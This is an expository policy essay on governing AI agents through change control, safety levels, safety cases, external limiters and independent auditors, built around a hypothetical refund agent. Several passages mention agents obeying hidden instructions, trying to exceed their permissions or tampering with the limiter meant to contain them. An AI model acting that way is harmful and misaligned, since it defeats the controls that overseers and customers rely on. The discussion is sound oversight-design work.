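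Reviewers still miss a lot. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) cites a study of 570 review comments at Microsoft, in which only 14% of the comments concerned defects and twice as many suggested code improvements. It also cites a study that found more defects after release in components whose changes had received little discussion, so careful review probably helps.

Automated tests can run on every version within minutes, but they find only the kinds of failure that someone thought to test for. Staged release limits the harm from failures the tests miss. Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 requests a day and a new version gets 5% of them wrong. If the retailer gives the new version 1% of requests on the first day, it makes about five mistakes instead of 500. The retailer can then move to 10%, 50% and finally all requests, as long as the error rate stays within a limit.

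Staged release works only if somebody checks the early decisions, because customers who receive too much money are unlikely to complain. It catches common faults early but often misses rare ones. A fault that affects one request in 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of appearing in the first 100.

A board can notice problems that none of these methods would catch, such as two teams planning conflicting changes for the same night. DORA would keep boards for coordination and for decisions that weigh business risk against speed. A board could usefully decide whether the refund agent should issue refunds on its own, but it would add little by reviewing each edit to the agent's instructions.

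### Where change control is compulsory

Some organisations must control changes whether or not they think it is worthwhile. Three sets of rules show how the work of writing these requirements can be divided.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Who wrote the details | What it requires | What the organisation decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control CM-3 in NIST's SP 800-53 | US federal agencies, for systems where a breach would do at least moderate harm | NIST | Review changes for their effect on security and privacy, record decisions, and oversee the process | Which changes to control, who oversees them, and how long to keep records |
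| Payment card standard PCI DSS | Businesses that handle card data, mainly through contracts | A council founded by the card networks | For each change, document the reason and security impact, get authorised approval, test it, and have a way back to a secure state | Who may approve, and the exact tests |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | European financial supervisors drafted them, and the European Commission adopted them | Record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify every change | Risk criteria and test thresholds |

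(The EU act, which has applied since January 2025, is also abbreviated to DORA but has nothing to do with the research programme.)

All three require approval, but none sets a general pass mark for tests or requires an outside authority to approve each release. The EU's detailed rules require the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request or carry it out. This independence is more useful than a minimum number of signatures because, as Wang and Liu observe, several approvals may all come under one person's final authority. A reviewer is independent only if that person can't normally override the reviewer's refusal.

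These rules already cover some agents. A bank that changes a customer-service agent is changing one of its IT systems, so the EU act applies. If the retailer's refund agent can access systems that process card data, PCI DSS also covers changes to that agent. But PCI DSS protects card data, so a change could meet all of the standard's requirements and still make the agent refuse twice as many valid claims.

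### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The failure of Knight Capital, an American broker, shows what a legal requirement for controls can and can't do. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what went wrong. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

In July 2012 Knight was adding code to its order router so that customers could use a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and didn't retest Power Peg.

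From 27 July, Knight copied the new code to its eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The exchange's programme didn't begin until 1 August, so Knight couldn't test the code on the programme's live orders during the staged release.

Before the market opened on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, the eighth server ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when customer orders had been filled. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades, and Knight ultimately lost more than $460 million.

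For over a year, an SEC rule had required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied. They had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that these worked, and had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Because of a drafting error, the chief executive confirmed in the annual certification only that Knight had "processes" for complying.

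The SEC obtained a $12 million settlement in its first case under the rule. That was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so the penalty could add little to the company's existing incentive to be careful. Penalties matter more when most of the harm falls on outsiders. We also can't tell from one disaster how many others the rule prevented.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the release could have prevented the events. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades accumulated, which could have reduced the damage if it had been connected to anything that could stop orders. An approval board would probably have helped less than either control, because a technician made the mistake while carrying out an approved change.

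Rolling back an agent could also fail. If the retailer restored the refund agent's old model but kept its new tools and instructions, it would be running a combination that nobody had tested. The retailer should rehearse restoring the complete configuration, and its payment software should enforce the spending limit whichever version is running.

### Approving changes in advance

Medical device makers face a problem closer to the retailer's. They may want to keep improving software that uses AI, but a significant change normally needs a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, a statute has let the FDA approve some future changes in advance, much as organizations do with ITIL's standard changes. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, a maker needs no further application for a change consistent with its approved plan.

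FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for industry, explains the three parts of a plan. Suppose a company sells software that flags suspected bleeding on brain scans:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, such as retraining the software on images from new scanners.
- The modification protocol sets out how the company will develop, test and release each change, and what results the new version must achieve.
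- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol reduces the risks.

When a new version is ready, the company checks whether the plan lists the change and whether it followed the plan's methods and met the plan's performance criteria. If both checks pass, it can release the version and keep a record. If either fails, it has to assess the change under the ordinary rules, and in most cases it will need a new application. A version that misses its performance target is therefore outside the plan even if the plan lists the change. Retraining the software to detect tumours would be outside the plan from the start.

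Plans are optional, and each is tied to the version of the device that the FDA approved with it. If the company makes a significant change outside the plan, it needs a new application that also covers the plan. When a company seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one, the U.S. Code requires it to use the existing device's version from before any changes under the plan. This prevents approvals from resting on versions the FDA never reviewed.

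The FDA lets each device maker propose criteria for its own product instead of setting one accuracy threshold for every device. It accepts or rejects those criteria before the maker knows whether the new version will pass, which reduces the temptation to lower a threshold after a bad result. One review can cover many updates, which partly answers the complaint that approvals slow companies down. But this works only for changes the maker can foresee and describe precisely.

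### A change plan for the refund agent

Suppose the retailer's agent already issues refunds of up to $100 by itself. A plan for the agent might pre-approve three kinds of change. The figures are illustrative.

| Planned change | Required before release | Release | Condition for rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording for an existing refund rule | Repeated tests of the changed rule and of a fresh sample of other requests | 1% of requests for two days, then 10%, then all | Overpayments or wrongful refusals exceed the launch version's rate by more than 0.5 percentage points |
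| New version of the same provider's model | The same tests, plus false claims and hidden instructions | A week in shadow mode, then 1%, 10%, 50% and all | The same, or any attempt to exceed the agent's permissions |
| New read-only source of parcel-tracking data | Tests with missing and incorrect data, and proof that the agent can't alter records or see other customers' parcels | 1% of requests for two days, then all | The same, or any exposure of another customer's data |

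Each test would use the same limit of 0.5 points. The plan would also name a reviewer for each change who is independent of whoever made it, and have the team rehearse restoring the previous configuration.

The plan would not cover a higher refund limit, a tool that changes bank details, a new country, warranty claims, a different model provider, or a planned change that failed its tests. If the provider altered the model without notice, the agent would go back to drafting refunds for clerks until it passed the tests again.

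The impact assessment has to consider how small losses accumulate. If each monthly update is allowed to be 0.5 points worse than the last, the agent could be 6 points worse after a year without ever failing a test. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes that each update improve on the current version in at least one chosen respect, while its other important abilities are compared with a fixed reference version. If the launch version is the reference, the total permitted decline stays at 0.5 points however many updates follow.

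Lonkar also requires the team to freeze an update before testing it on fresh cases, so that the team can't keep adjusting the instructions until the agent passes that particular test. Failing a permissions check or any other mandatory check blocks the update, as in the ProofAgent Index. An update that passes then goes to a limited live trial. Lonkar has tested the statistics in a simulation but has not tested the scheme on a real agent, and fresh cases cost money. The bound he uses would require about 60,000 paired test cases to measure a difference to within one percentage point, though less conservative methods could need far fewer.

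### What companies let agents change

Research on agents that operate other software suggests that few are advanced enough to need such a plan. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, reviewed 22 systems that use language models to diagnose and repair faults in online services. Fourteen only advised people, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes, but only within tight limits.

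Zhao and colleagues also graded the evidence for each system. The lowest grade was for tests on prepared data, and the highest was for a controlled comparison in live operation that measured both recovery and harmful side effects. Neither of the two systems that could make changes had evidence of the highest grade; one had a user study and the other had tests in a simulated environment. The fact that an agent is in use shows that people find it useful, but not that services recover faster or that the agent does no damage.

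*The Digital Apprentice* and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) both recommend widening an agent's authority separately for each class of action, so the refund agent's success at changing delivery dates would not justify letting it move money. This suits change control well because each new class of action becomes its own normal change.

Jarmak also distinguishes a gate that can stop an action from a review that only records an objection. The retailer can find out which it has by having a clerk reject a test refund and checking whether the payment still goes through.

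Farrag and Saber looked for such gates in the documentation of four coding agents, GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Of the 18 checks they tabulated, 15 could hold up work until they were complete, but 13 of those depended on a setting or mode, or allowed some people to bypass them. The other two had neither limitation. Copilot's agent can't approve or merge its own proposed changes, and Devin needs a person's explicit approval for each release through its hosting feature.

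The approver can be an agent instead of a person. Cursor offers a feature in which an agent approves proposed changes that it rates below a risk level the customer has chosen, though Cursor's terms still make the customer responsible for evaluating the agent's suggestions. On GitHub, automated workflows by default wait for a person to approve them before running on changes by Copilot's agent, but a customer can switch this off. Even with the setting on, someone can approve the workflows without reading the code.

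The study covers what vendors documented in 2026, so it doesn't show how many customers switch the checks off. But it does show that if a statute required only "approval" of an agent's changes, a company might comply with an automated approval or a careless click. To prevent this, the statute would have to specify who may approve, what that person must examine, and whether the software can proceed without approval.

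### Where the comparison breaks down

The parts of change control that transfer best to AI agents don't depend on how the software works inside. A retailer can record every version of its agent, stop people from approving their own changes, release changes in stages and enforce spending limits outside the model. Governments have required similar procedures for years while letting organisations set most of the details. A law could do the same for agents and require outside approval only for large increases in an agent's authority.

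Peer review transfers less well to agents, because DORA's evidence in its favour comes from software teams whose reviewers could usually read a change and work out what it would do. A reviewer of an agent's new instructions has to rely much more on test results, which can vary from run to run. If the retailer replaces its approval board with a colleague's quick reading, it also needs the repeated tests and the staged release to make up for what the reviewer can't see.

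The biggest difference is that change control starts when somebody requests a change, while an agent's behaviour can shift without a request. The provider may update the model, the agent may store a misleading memory, or fraudsters may find a new way to phrase a false claim. The retailer could catch some of these shifts by running the same 200 test requests every night and treating a clear drop in the results as an unapproved change. It would then reduce the agent's authority before looking for the cause. New kinds of fraud wouldn't appear in those 200 requests, so clerks would also have to check a random sample of live refunds for as long as the agent was in use.

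## How safety-critical industries turn standards into obligations

Change-control rules require companies to test changes but mostly let them decide how thorough the tests should be. Engineers who build chemical plants and aircraft have less choice, because their standards require more care when a failure could cause more harm. Companies may in principle use other methods, but few do.

### Safety integrity levels

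IEC 61508 is a standard for electrical and electronic systems that prevent accidents, such as emergency shutdown systems and railway signals. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards committees, publishes it. Under the standard, engineers assign a safety integrity level (SIL) to each safety function, such as opening a valve before a vessel bursts. The SIL limits how often the function may fail dangerously.

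| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Factor by which it reduces the risk | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The middle two columns apply to functions that the plant needs no more than once a year. The last column applies to functions in frequent or constant use.

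In an overview of the standard, IEC (2022) gives the example of a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. The valve has to reduce the risk by a factor of 150. Such a figure might come from the following calculation. Engineers estimate that without the valve the vessel would burst once in 10 years and kill a worker. The company decides that it can tolerate such an accident at most once in 1,500 years, so

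$$\text{risk reduction} = \frac{1500}{10} = 150 \qquad \text{chance of failure} \le \frac{1}{150} \approx 0.0067$$

This falls within SIL 2. If the vessel also has a separate mechanical relief valve that works nine times out of ten, that valve reduces the risk by a factor of 10, so the electronic one needs to provide only a factor of 15, which is SIL 1.

(The levels are easy to misread. One of IEC's own slides puts a risk reduction of 80 in SIL 2, although the table beside it makes it SIL 1. Rabanser and colleagues give SIL 4 a limit ten times stricter than the standard's. A law that cited the levels would have to repeat the numbers.)

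Engineers can calculate how often a valve will fail from how quickly its parts wear out. Software doesn't wear out and fails because somebody made a mistake, so IEC 61508 calls for more demanding design and checking methods at higher safety integrity levels. IEC's overview cites a study by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, of 34 control-system failures. The main cause was a faulty specification in 44% of the cases and a later change to the system in 20%. These shares are rough because the sample is small, but they suggest that many of the systems worked as specified and failed because the specification was wrong. A refund agent that correctly follows a bad refund policy would have the same problem.

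### Levels for aircraft software

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, dates from 2011. Two industry bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, wrote it together. It sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have. Each level has a number of objectives, such as showing that every requirement has a test. Some objectives require what the standard calls independence, meaning that someone other than the author must do the checking.

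| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually many deaths and the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every condition must be shown to affect the outcome |
| B | Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew that can barely cope | 69 | 18 | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
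| C | Major: much less margin for error, possibly injuries | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | 2 | No minimum |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | No minimum |

At level A, 25 of the 30 objectives that require independence concern verification, such as checking the code against its detailed requirements, and at level B, 13 of the 18 do. At levels C and D, only quality assurance requires independence, which means someone outside the development team confirms that the developers followed their plans.

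The retailer's payment software illustrates the last column. Suppose it pays a refund only if a clerk has approved it and the amount is at most $100. Testing one approved request for $50 is enough to run every statement. Level B would also require a request that the software should refuse, such as an unapproved one for $50. Level A would add an approved request for $150, to show each condition's effect separately. If a programmer had mistyped the limit as $1,000, only this last test would reveal the error.

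The developer must also link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?*, a vendor guide, describes this traceability as central to what auditors expect. DO-178C doesn't set a failure rate for software, because no practical amount of testing could confirm the very low rates aviation needs. It relies on evidence of careful work, which protects better against coding errors than against bad requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the flight-control software did what its specification required.

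### How an optional standard becomes hard to refuse

US regulations require that catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems be extremely improbable, but don't explain how to write the software. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular, accepts the standard DO-178C as one way to comply. It states that it is neither mandatory nor a regulation, but a company that chooses this route must follow it in all applicable respects. This includes meeting every objective for its software's level, submitting the main documents and letting the FAA see the rest on request. Without a certificate, the company can't sell the aircraft for passenger service.

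A company may propose another method. In Europe, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) requires an alternative to be equally safe and to have the regulator's approval for the specific product. Inventing a method and proving it equivalent costs more than following the standard, so this option mostly matters for new technology.

This arrangement also works fairly well when rules become outdated. The FAA can accept a new edition of the standard without asking Congress to change the law, and it can phase out the old one gradually. A company may keep using its processes from the previous edition, DO-178B, if it has no known deficiencies in them, has used them for certified software of at least the same level, and isn't changing them significantly.

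IEC 61508 gains force less directly. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE's *Functional safety* describes the British edition of the standard as the general benchmark of good practice. HSE uses it to judge whether a company has done what is reasonably practicable, according to *David Lewis discusses the value of adopting a new international standard*. A plant that ignores the standard therefore has to persuade an inspector that its own method is good enough. If the case goes to court, the act requires the employer to prove that doing more wasn't reasonably practicable.

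Even for systems with low or unknown reliability, HSE advises its inspectors to look for periodic tests that reveal hidden faults and for control over who can change the software. Contracts extend the standard further, because a plant's owner can require a supplier to deliver a shutdown system that meets SIL 2 and sue if the system falls short.

The regulator can also help write the method. HSE funded the procedure for machine controls described in *A methodology for the assignment of safety integrity levels (SILs)*, and the IEC accepted it for an annex to its machinery standard.

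In both industries, the law sets a goal, experts write a method for meeting it, and an authority decides whether a company's evidence shows it has met the goal. Legislators don't have to choose test coverage or failure rates, and companies can use a better method if they can justify it. The EU's Code of Practice for the most capable AI models works similarly.

The arrangement has drawbacks. RTCA and the IEC sell their standards, so a small company has to pay even to read them. The arrangement also needs a goal that people broadly share. Everyone wants aircraft not to crash, but retailers and customers may disagree about how many valid refund claims an agent should be allowed to refuse. No legislature has yet set such a goal for refund agents.

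### Safety cases and who judges them

When a technology is too new for a detailed standard, a regulator can ask the company for a safety case, a structured argument that its system is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties that argument to a given context, so a safety case for a refund agent with a $100 limit wouldn't cover one with a $10,000 limit.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. The templates cover autonomous systems with machine-learning components and divide a case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for any test to confirm, so the company breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one.

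For example, the retailer might claim that its agent can't pay out more than $300,000 a day. It would need to show that every refund passes through the payment software, that this software stops payments at the limit, and that the agent can't change the limit. Network settings, test results and a list of permissions could serve as evidence. The retailer would also have to justify why these three points are enough to support its claim.

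Bloomfield and colleagues recommend writing down reasons to doubt the case, which they call defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a second tool through which the agent can issue gift cards. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for a claim, such as the possibility that the retailer might have run its tests on last month's version. The retailer has to answer each defeater with new evidence or a change to the system, such as a limit that includes gift cards.

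The company that creates the risk normally writes the safety case, and an authority judges it. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain prohibited offshore installations from operating until the regulator had accepted their safety cases. Large chemical sites must submit safety reports. HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports* helps assessors compare a site's control systems with accepted good practice, including the version of IEC 61508 for the process industries. For AI, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that frontier developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It doesn't cover companies that build products on those systems, such as the retailer.

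A safety case can also be an expensive formality. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case, completed about a year earlier, should have identified the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe and looked for support for that conclusion. The review also found that an outside adviser had endorsed the result without proper checks.

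OpenAI has begun to apply the idea of a safety case to training. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company aspires for this documentation to amount to a safety case, but it doubted that a case for an AI model could yet be as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover deployment, inside or outside the company.

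*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the review, in which someone from outside the training team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent report, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff discover a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, they must start a plan to pause every affected run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument.

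The dissent report is a good way to find defeaters, and giving each reviewer a veto is stricter than a majority vote. But the people who write the safety case and the people who judge it work for the same company, which loses money whenever a run stops. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before using a model internally or releasing it, but it does not need a regulator to accept the safety case.

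At the end of November, OpenAI called for limits across the industry, partly because its pause in September had set it back while rivals kept working. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggests combining other evaluations with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it measures ability, whereas IEC 61508 and DO-178C set levels according to the harm a failure would cause. Under those standards, a very capable system that can't hurt anyone would get the lowest level or none. Developers who adopted a perplexity threshold would still have to judge separately what the model can access.

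### Where agents don't fit

Both standards assume that engineers can specify what a system should do. The pressure valve has to open within two seconds at 2.6 bar, and anyone can check whether it did. The retailer can write "refund parcels that never arrived", but that rule doesn't settle what to do when a customer reports that the parcel arrived empty, or that a neighbour took it in and then moved away. A specification that covered every such case would settle most of the agent's decisions in advance, leaving little need for a language model.

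Traceability is also a problem, because the effect of each sentence in the agent's instructions depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote individually. Test coverage stops being a useful measure too, because a single request runs nearly all the code in a neural network. The developer could reach almost complete statement coverage by testing one refund and learn almost nothing about how the agent would handle others.

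The third assumption is that the environment is bounded. Pressure in a vessel can only rise or fall, whereas customers can type anything to an agent. Engineers of self-driving cars handle this by defining an operational design domain, the conditions under which they claim the car is safe, such as dry motorways in daylight. A retailer could define one for its agent by country, language, product and type of claim. The software could easily detect the country, but it might miss an unfamiliar kind of fraud that looks like an ordinary claim.

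The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults in functions at SIL 2 and above, so applying either standard directly to a language-model agent isn't very promising. A regulator could lower the requirements until agents passed, but then the level would no longer mean the same thing for an agent as it does for a valve.

### Certifying a limiter around the agent

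A more promising approach is to leave the agent uncertified and put a limiter around it, a simpler piece of software or hardware that blocks dangerous actions whatever the agent requests. Engineers can specify the limiter, trace its requirements and test it by the usual methods. One of the templates by Bloomfield and colleagues uses such a limiter, with three guards that monitor the system's surroundings, health and behaviour.

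Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that an agent needs three limiters because the necessary information arrives at different times. They describe a robot that a caregiver has asked to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if necessary:

- Before the robot looks at its surroundings, the user layer checks the plan against the request and the rules. It rejects a plan that enters a room during rest hours.
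- Once sensor data is available, the operational layer checks whether the robot is in conditions for which it has a certificate. It blocks the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way, and it can reduce the robot's autonomy or the number of steps it may take before a check.
- While the robot moves, the functional layer enforces physical limits such as its maximum speed.

Each layer guarantees something with a stated probability, provided that the previous layer has done its job. If the probabilities are $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the chance that all three guarantees hold is at least

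$$p_1 + p_2 + p_3 - 2$$

If each layer works 99.9% of the time, the whole system is safe at least 99.7% of the time. An agent that handles 10,000 refunds a day could still have up to 30 breaches daily. If each layer works 60% of the time, the formula gives a negative number, so it provides no guarantee.

The argument for three separate layers is strongest for robots. The retailer's payment software can check the customer, order and amount at the same time, so one well-placed check may replace two layers. Bensalem and colleagues are more clearly right that a filter on the agent's text can't detect whether a room is occupied or a parcel has arrived.

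Working limiters already exist for parts of the problem. Bensalem and colleagues report that Agent-C, which uses formal logic to express rules about the order of actions, achieved perfect compliance on retail and airline benchmarks. Such a rule might require the agent to verify a customer's identity before changing an order. But that result covers only rules that someone has written down. ShieldAgent, which extracts rules from policy documents, found 90.1% of the relevant ones, and a limiter can't enforce the rules it missed.

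Bensalem and colleagues identify three open problems. The probabilities have to come from records of the agent's runs, which aren't independent of each other. The guarantees need to weaken gradually and visibly when conditions drift from those of the original tests. And nobody has extended the scheme to several agents working together. The proposed architecture is a sketch, so there is no certified example to show that the layers work in practice.

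The agent must also be unable to tamper with the limiter. In 2017 attackers used the Triton malware to break into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. If a plant connects its agent to the network that configures its safety controllers, the agent could disable the valve meant to contain it. The calculation that put the valve in SIL 2 would then no longer be valid.

### Assigning levels to two agents

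Suppose an agent takes over the controls of the vessel in the earlier example. Under IEC 61508, engineers can't assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, unless they have built it to the standard. By the 3/n rule, supporting even that rate for an agent would take 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, or 34 years at one plant.

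The engineers can avoid estimating how often the agent makes mistakes by assuming the worst, that it constantly pushes the pressure towards the danger point. The valve is then in constant use, and its limit comes from the last column of the SIL table. One burst in 1,500 years is about 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is SIL 3. Replacing the ordinary controls with an agent would therefore raise the valve's level from 2 to 3. On DO-178C's scale, a failure that could kill one worker corresponds roughly to level B, whose 69 objectives are demanding but achievable for the valve's few hundred lines of code.

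This answer covers only the pressure. The agent might release a toxic gas through a vent it is allowed to open, and the engineers wouldn't have built a limiter for that hazard if they hadn't listed it. A limiter also needs a safe state to fall back on. Cutting off the agent's commands may be safe when a vessel is filling, but some reactions overheat if the cooling stops, so the limiter would also have to take over the cooling.

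The method helps least when the agent itself is the safeguard. The company might want it to recognise a gas leak from sensor readings and workers' messages, then shut down the plant. At SIL 2, it could miss at most one leak in 100. About 300 successful trials would support that number, but only if the staged leaks resembled real ones and the model never changed. Even then, the company would have no specification to check the agent against. The sensible choice is to have ordinary gas detectors trigger the shutdown, use the agent for an additional warning, and leave it out of the risk calculation.

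Taken literally, the two standards would require almost nothing of the refund agent. A wrong refund injures nobody, so the agent would be at level E, which has no objectives. The retailer could still borrow the method and treat lost money as the hazard. Suppose the agent without a limit would exceed $300,000 in a day once every two years, and the retailer can tolerate this once in 100 years. The limit must then reduce the risk by a factor of 50, which corresponds to SIL 1. Simple payment software should be able to meet that level.

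That solution doesn't work for wrongful refusals, because a limiter would have to recognise valid claims to block them. The retailer could hold every refusal for a clerk to review, but then the level would depend on the clerk's reliability.

The calculation for the daily limit also depends on how often the retailer is willing to tolerate the loss, which engineering can't determine. If it tolerated the loss once in 1,000 years instead of once in 100, the same limit would have to meet SIL 2. The retailer can reasonably make that choice itself when only its own money is at risk, but a worker whose life is at risk or a customer who could lose a refund also has a claim to be heard.

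## Who is placed to set the thresholds and check them

The retailer's customers and the worker beside the pressure vessel can't test an agent themselves, so someone has to do it for them. Whoever does must understand the agent well enough to choose a sensible threshold and be willing to fail a company that wants to pass, but the people who know the most about the agent usually work for that company.

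### What the developer and the deployer can each see

The developer of the model behind the refund agent knows how it trained the model and how the model behaves with its safeguards off. It also hears about failures from thousands of customers. But it doesn't know that this retailer has given the agent a payment credential, or that the retailer's policy page is out of date. The retailer can find out both, but it doesn't know what was in the training data or when the developer will next update the model.

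Neither company can therefore complete the gate alone. A sensible division for the refund agent would look like this:

| What the gate needs | Who supplies it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at which the model obeys hidden instructions | Developer; the retailer repeats a smaller test with its own tools | The developer can run thousands of attacks once for all its customers |
| Notice of updates and access to the old version | Developer | Only the developer controls the model |
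| Limits on credentials and spending | Retailer | Only the retailer knows what the agent needs to do |
| Rates of overpayment and wrongful refusal | Retailer | Both depend on its policy and customers |
| Reports of new failures | Both | Each sees failures that the other misses |

Suppose the developer finds that its model obeys a hidden instruction once in 200 attempts. By the 3/n rule, the retailer would need about 600 trials without a failure to show that its own agent does no worse. But only the retailer can work out what the rate means in practice. If ten customers a day plant such instructions, the agent will obey one about every 20 days. Payment software that limits each refund to the customer's own orders would make most of those failures harmless.

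When two companies split a gate, each may assume the other has done a check. A contract can prevent this by naming who supplies the evidence for each criterion. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that the White House's legislative framework of March 2026 also favours a clearer division of responsibility between developers and deployers, though the framework only makes recommendations to Congress. The FRONTIER Act would put the lightest requirements on companies that only use other companies' AI tools, as Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The Act would therefore leave the retailer's half of the gate mostly up to the retailer.

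The party that knows the most is well placed to supply the evidence, but not always to set the threshold. The retailer has good reason to limit overpayments strictly, but wrongful refusals save it money, at least at first, so someone else should set the threshold for those.

### Eight candidates

| Candidate | Knowledge | Independence | Speed | Legal authority | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
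| Developer | Best on the model | None over its own release | Days or weeks | Its own models and contracts | Owners, customers, courts |
| Deployer | Best on the use | None where errors save it money | Days or weeks | Its own agent | Owners, customers, courts |
| Standards body | Pooled from its members | Depends on who can afford to take part | Years | None, unless a law or contract cites the standard | Mainly its members |
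| Licensed verifier | What it finds in the developer's records | Weak if the developer chooses and pays it | Weeks or months | Usually only to report | The licensing office and its clients |
| Sector regulator | Harms and complaints in one industry | Fairly strong | Slow for rules, faster for orders | Strong within its sector | Legislature and courts |
| National AI institute | Tests of many developers' models | Strong from industry, weaker from government | Weeks | Usually none | Ministers or the president |
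| Security agency | Secret threats and attack methods | Strong from industry, but with interests of its own | Weeks | Whatever statute grants | Government, mostly in private |
| International body | Incidents in many countries, if governments share them | Potentially strong | Slow | Whatever governments grant | Member governments |

A sector regulator is the natural choice to set and check the threshold for wrongful refusals. A consumer protection agency already receives complaints about refused refunds and can compare shops. In the United States, the Fair Credit Billing Act also lets credit-card customers dispute charges for goods that never arrived. If the refund agent rejects a valid claim, the customer can go to the card issuer, and a successful dispute creates a record of the error that the retailer doesn't control. The regulator could set a maximum rate for such disputes without knowing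 much about language models. Some customers will give up before complaining, so the regulator would still need someone to check a random sample of refusals.

Security agencies are better placed to judge whether a model could help with serious cyberattacks, because they know classified attack methods. But the NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. For years it kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret so that it could exploit it. Its tool for doing so was stolen, and attackers used it in the WannaCry outbreak of 2017. An agency that benefits from a model's ability to find flaws has reasons both to restrict that ability and to preserve it.

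### Auditors whom the audited company pays

The best evidence on whether paid outside auditors tell the truth comes from Gujarat, in western India. The state required its most polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants with the state's environmental regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

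About half the plants, chosen at random, moved to a new system in which the researchers assigned each plant's auditor at random and paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed fee high enough to cover proper measurement. Engineers also remeasured a random sample of the chimneys and pipes the auditors had checked. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Plants under the new system then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much pollution varies between plants), and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random.

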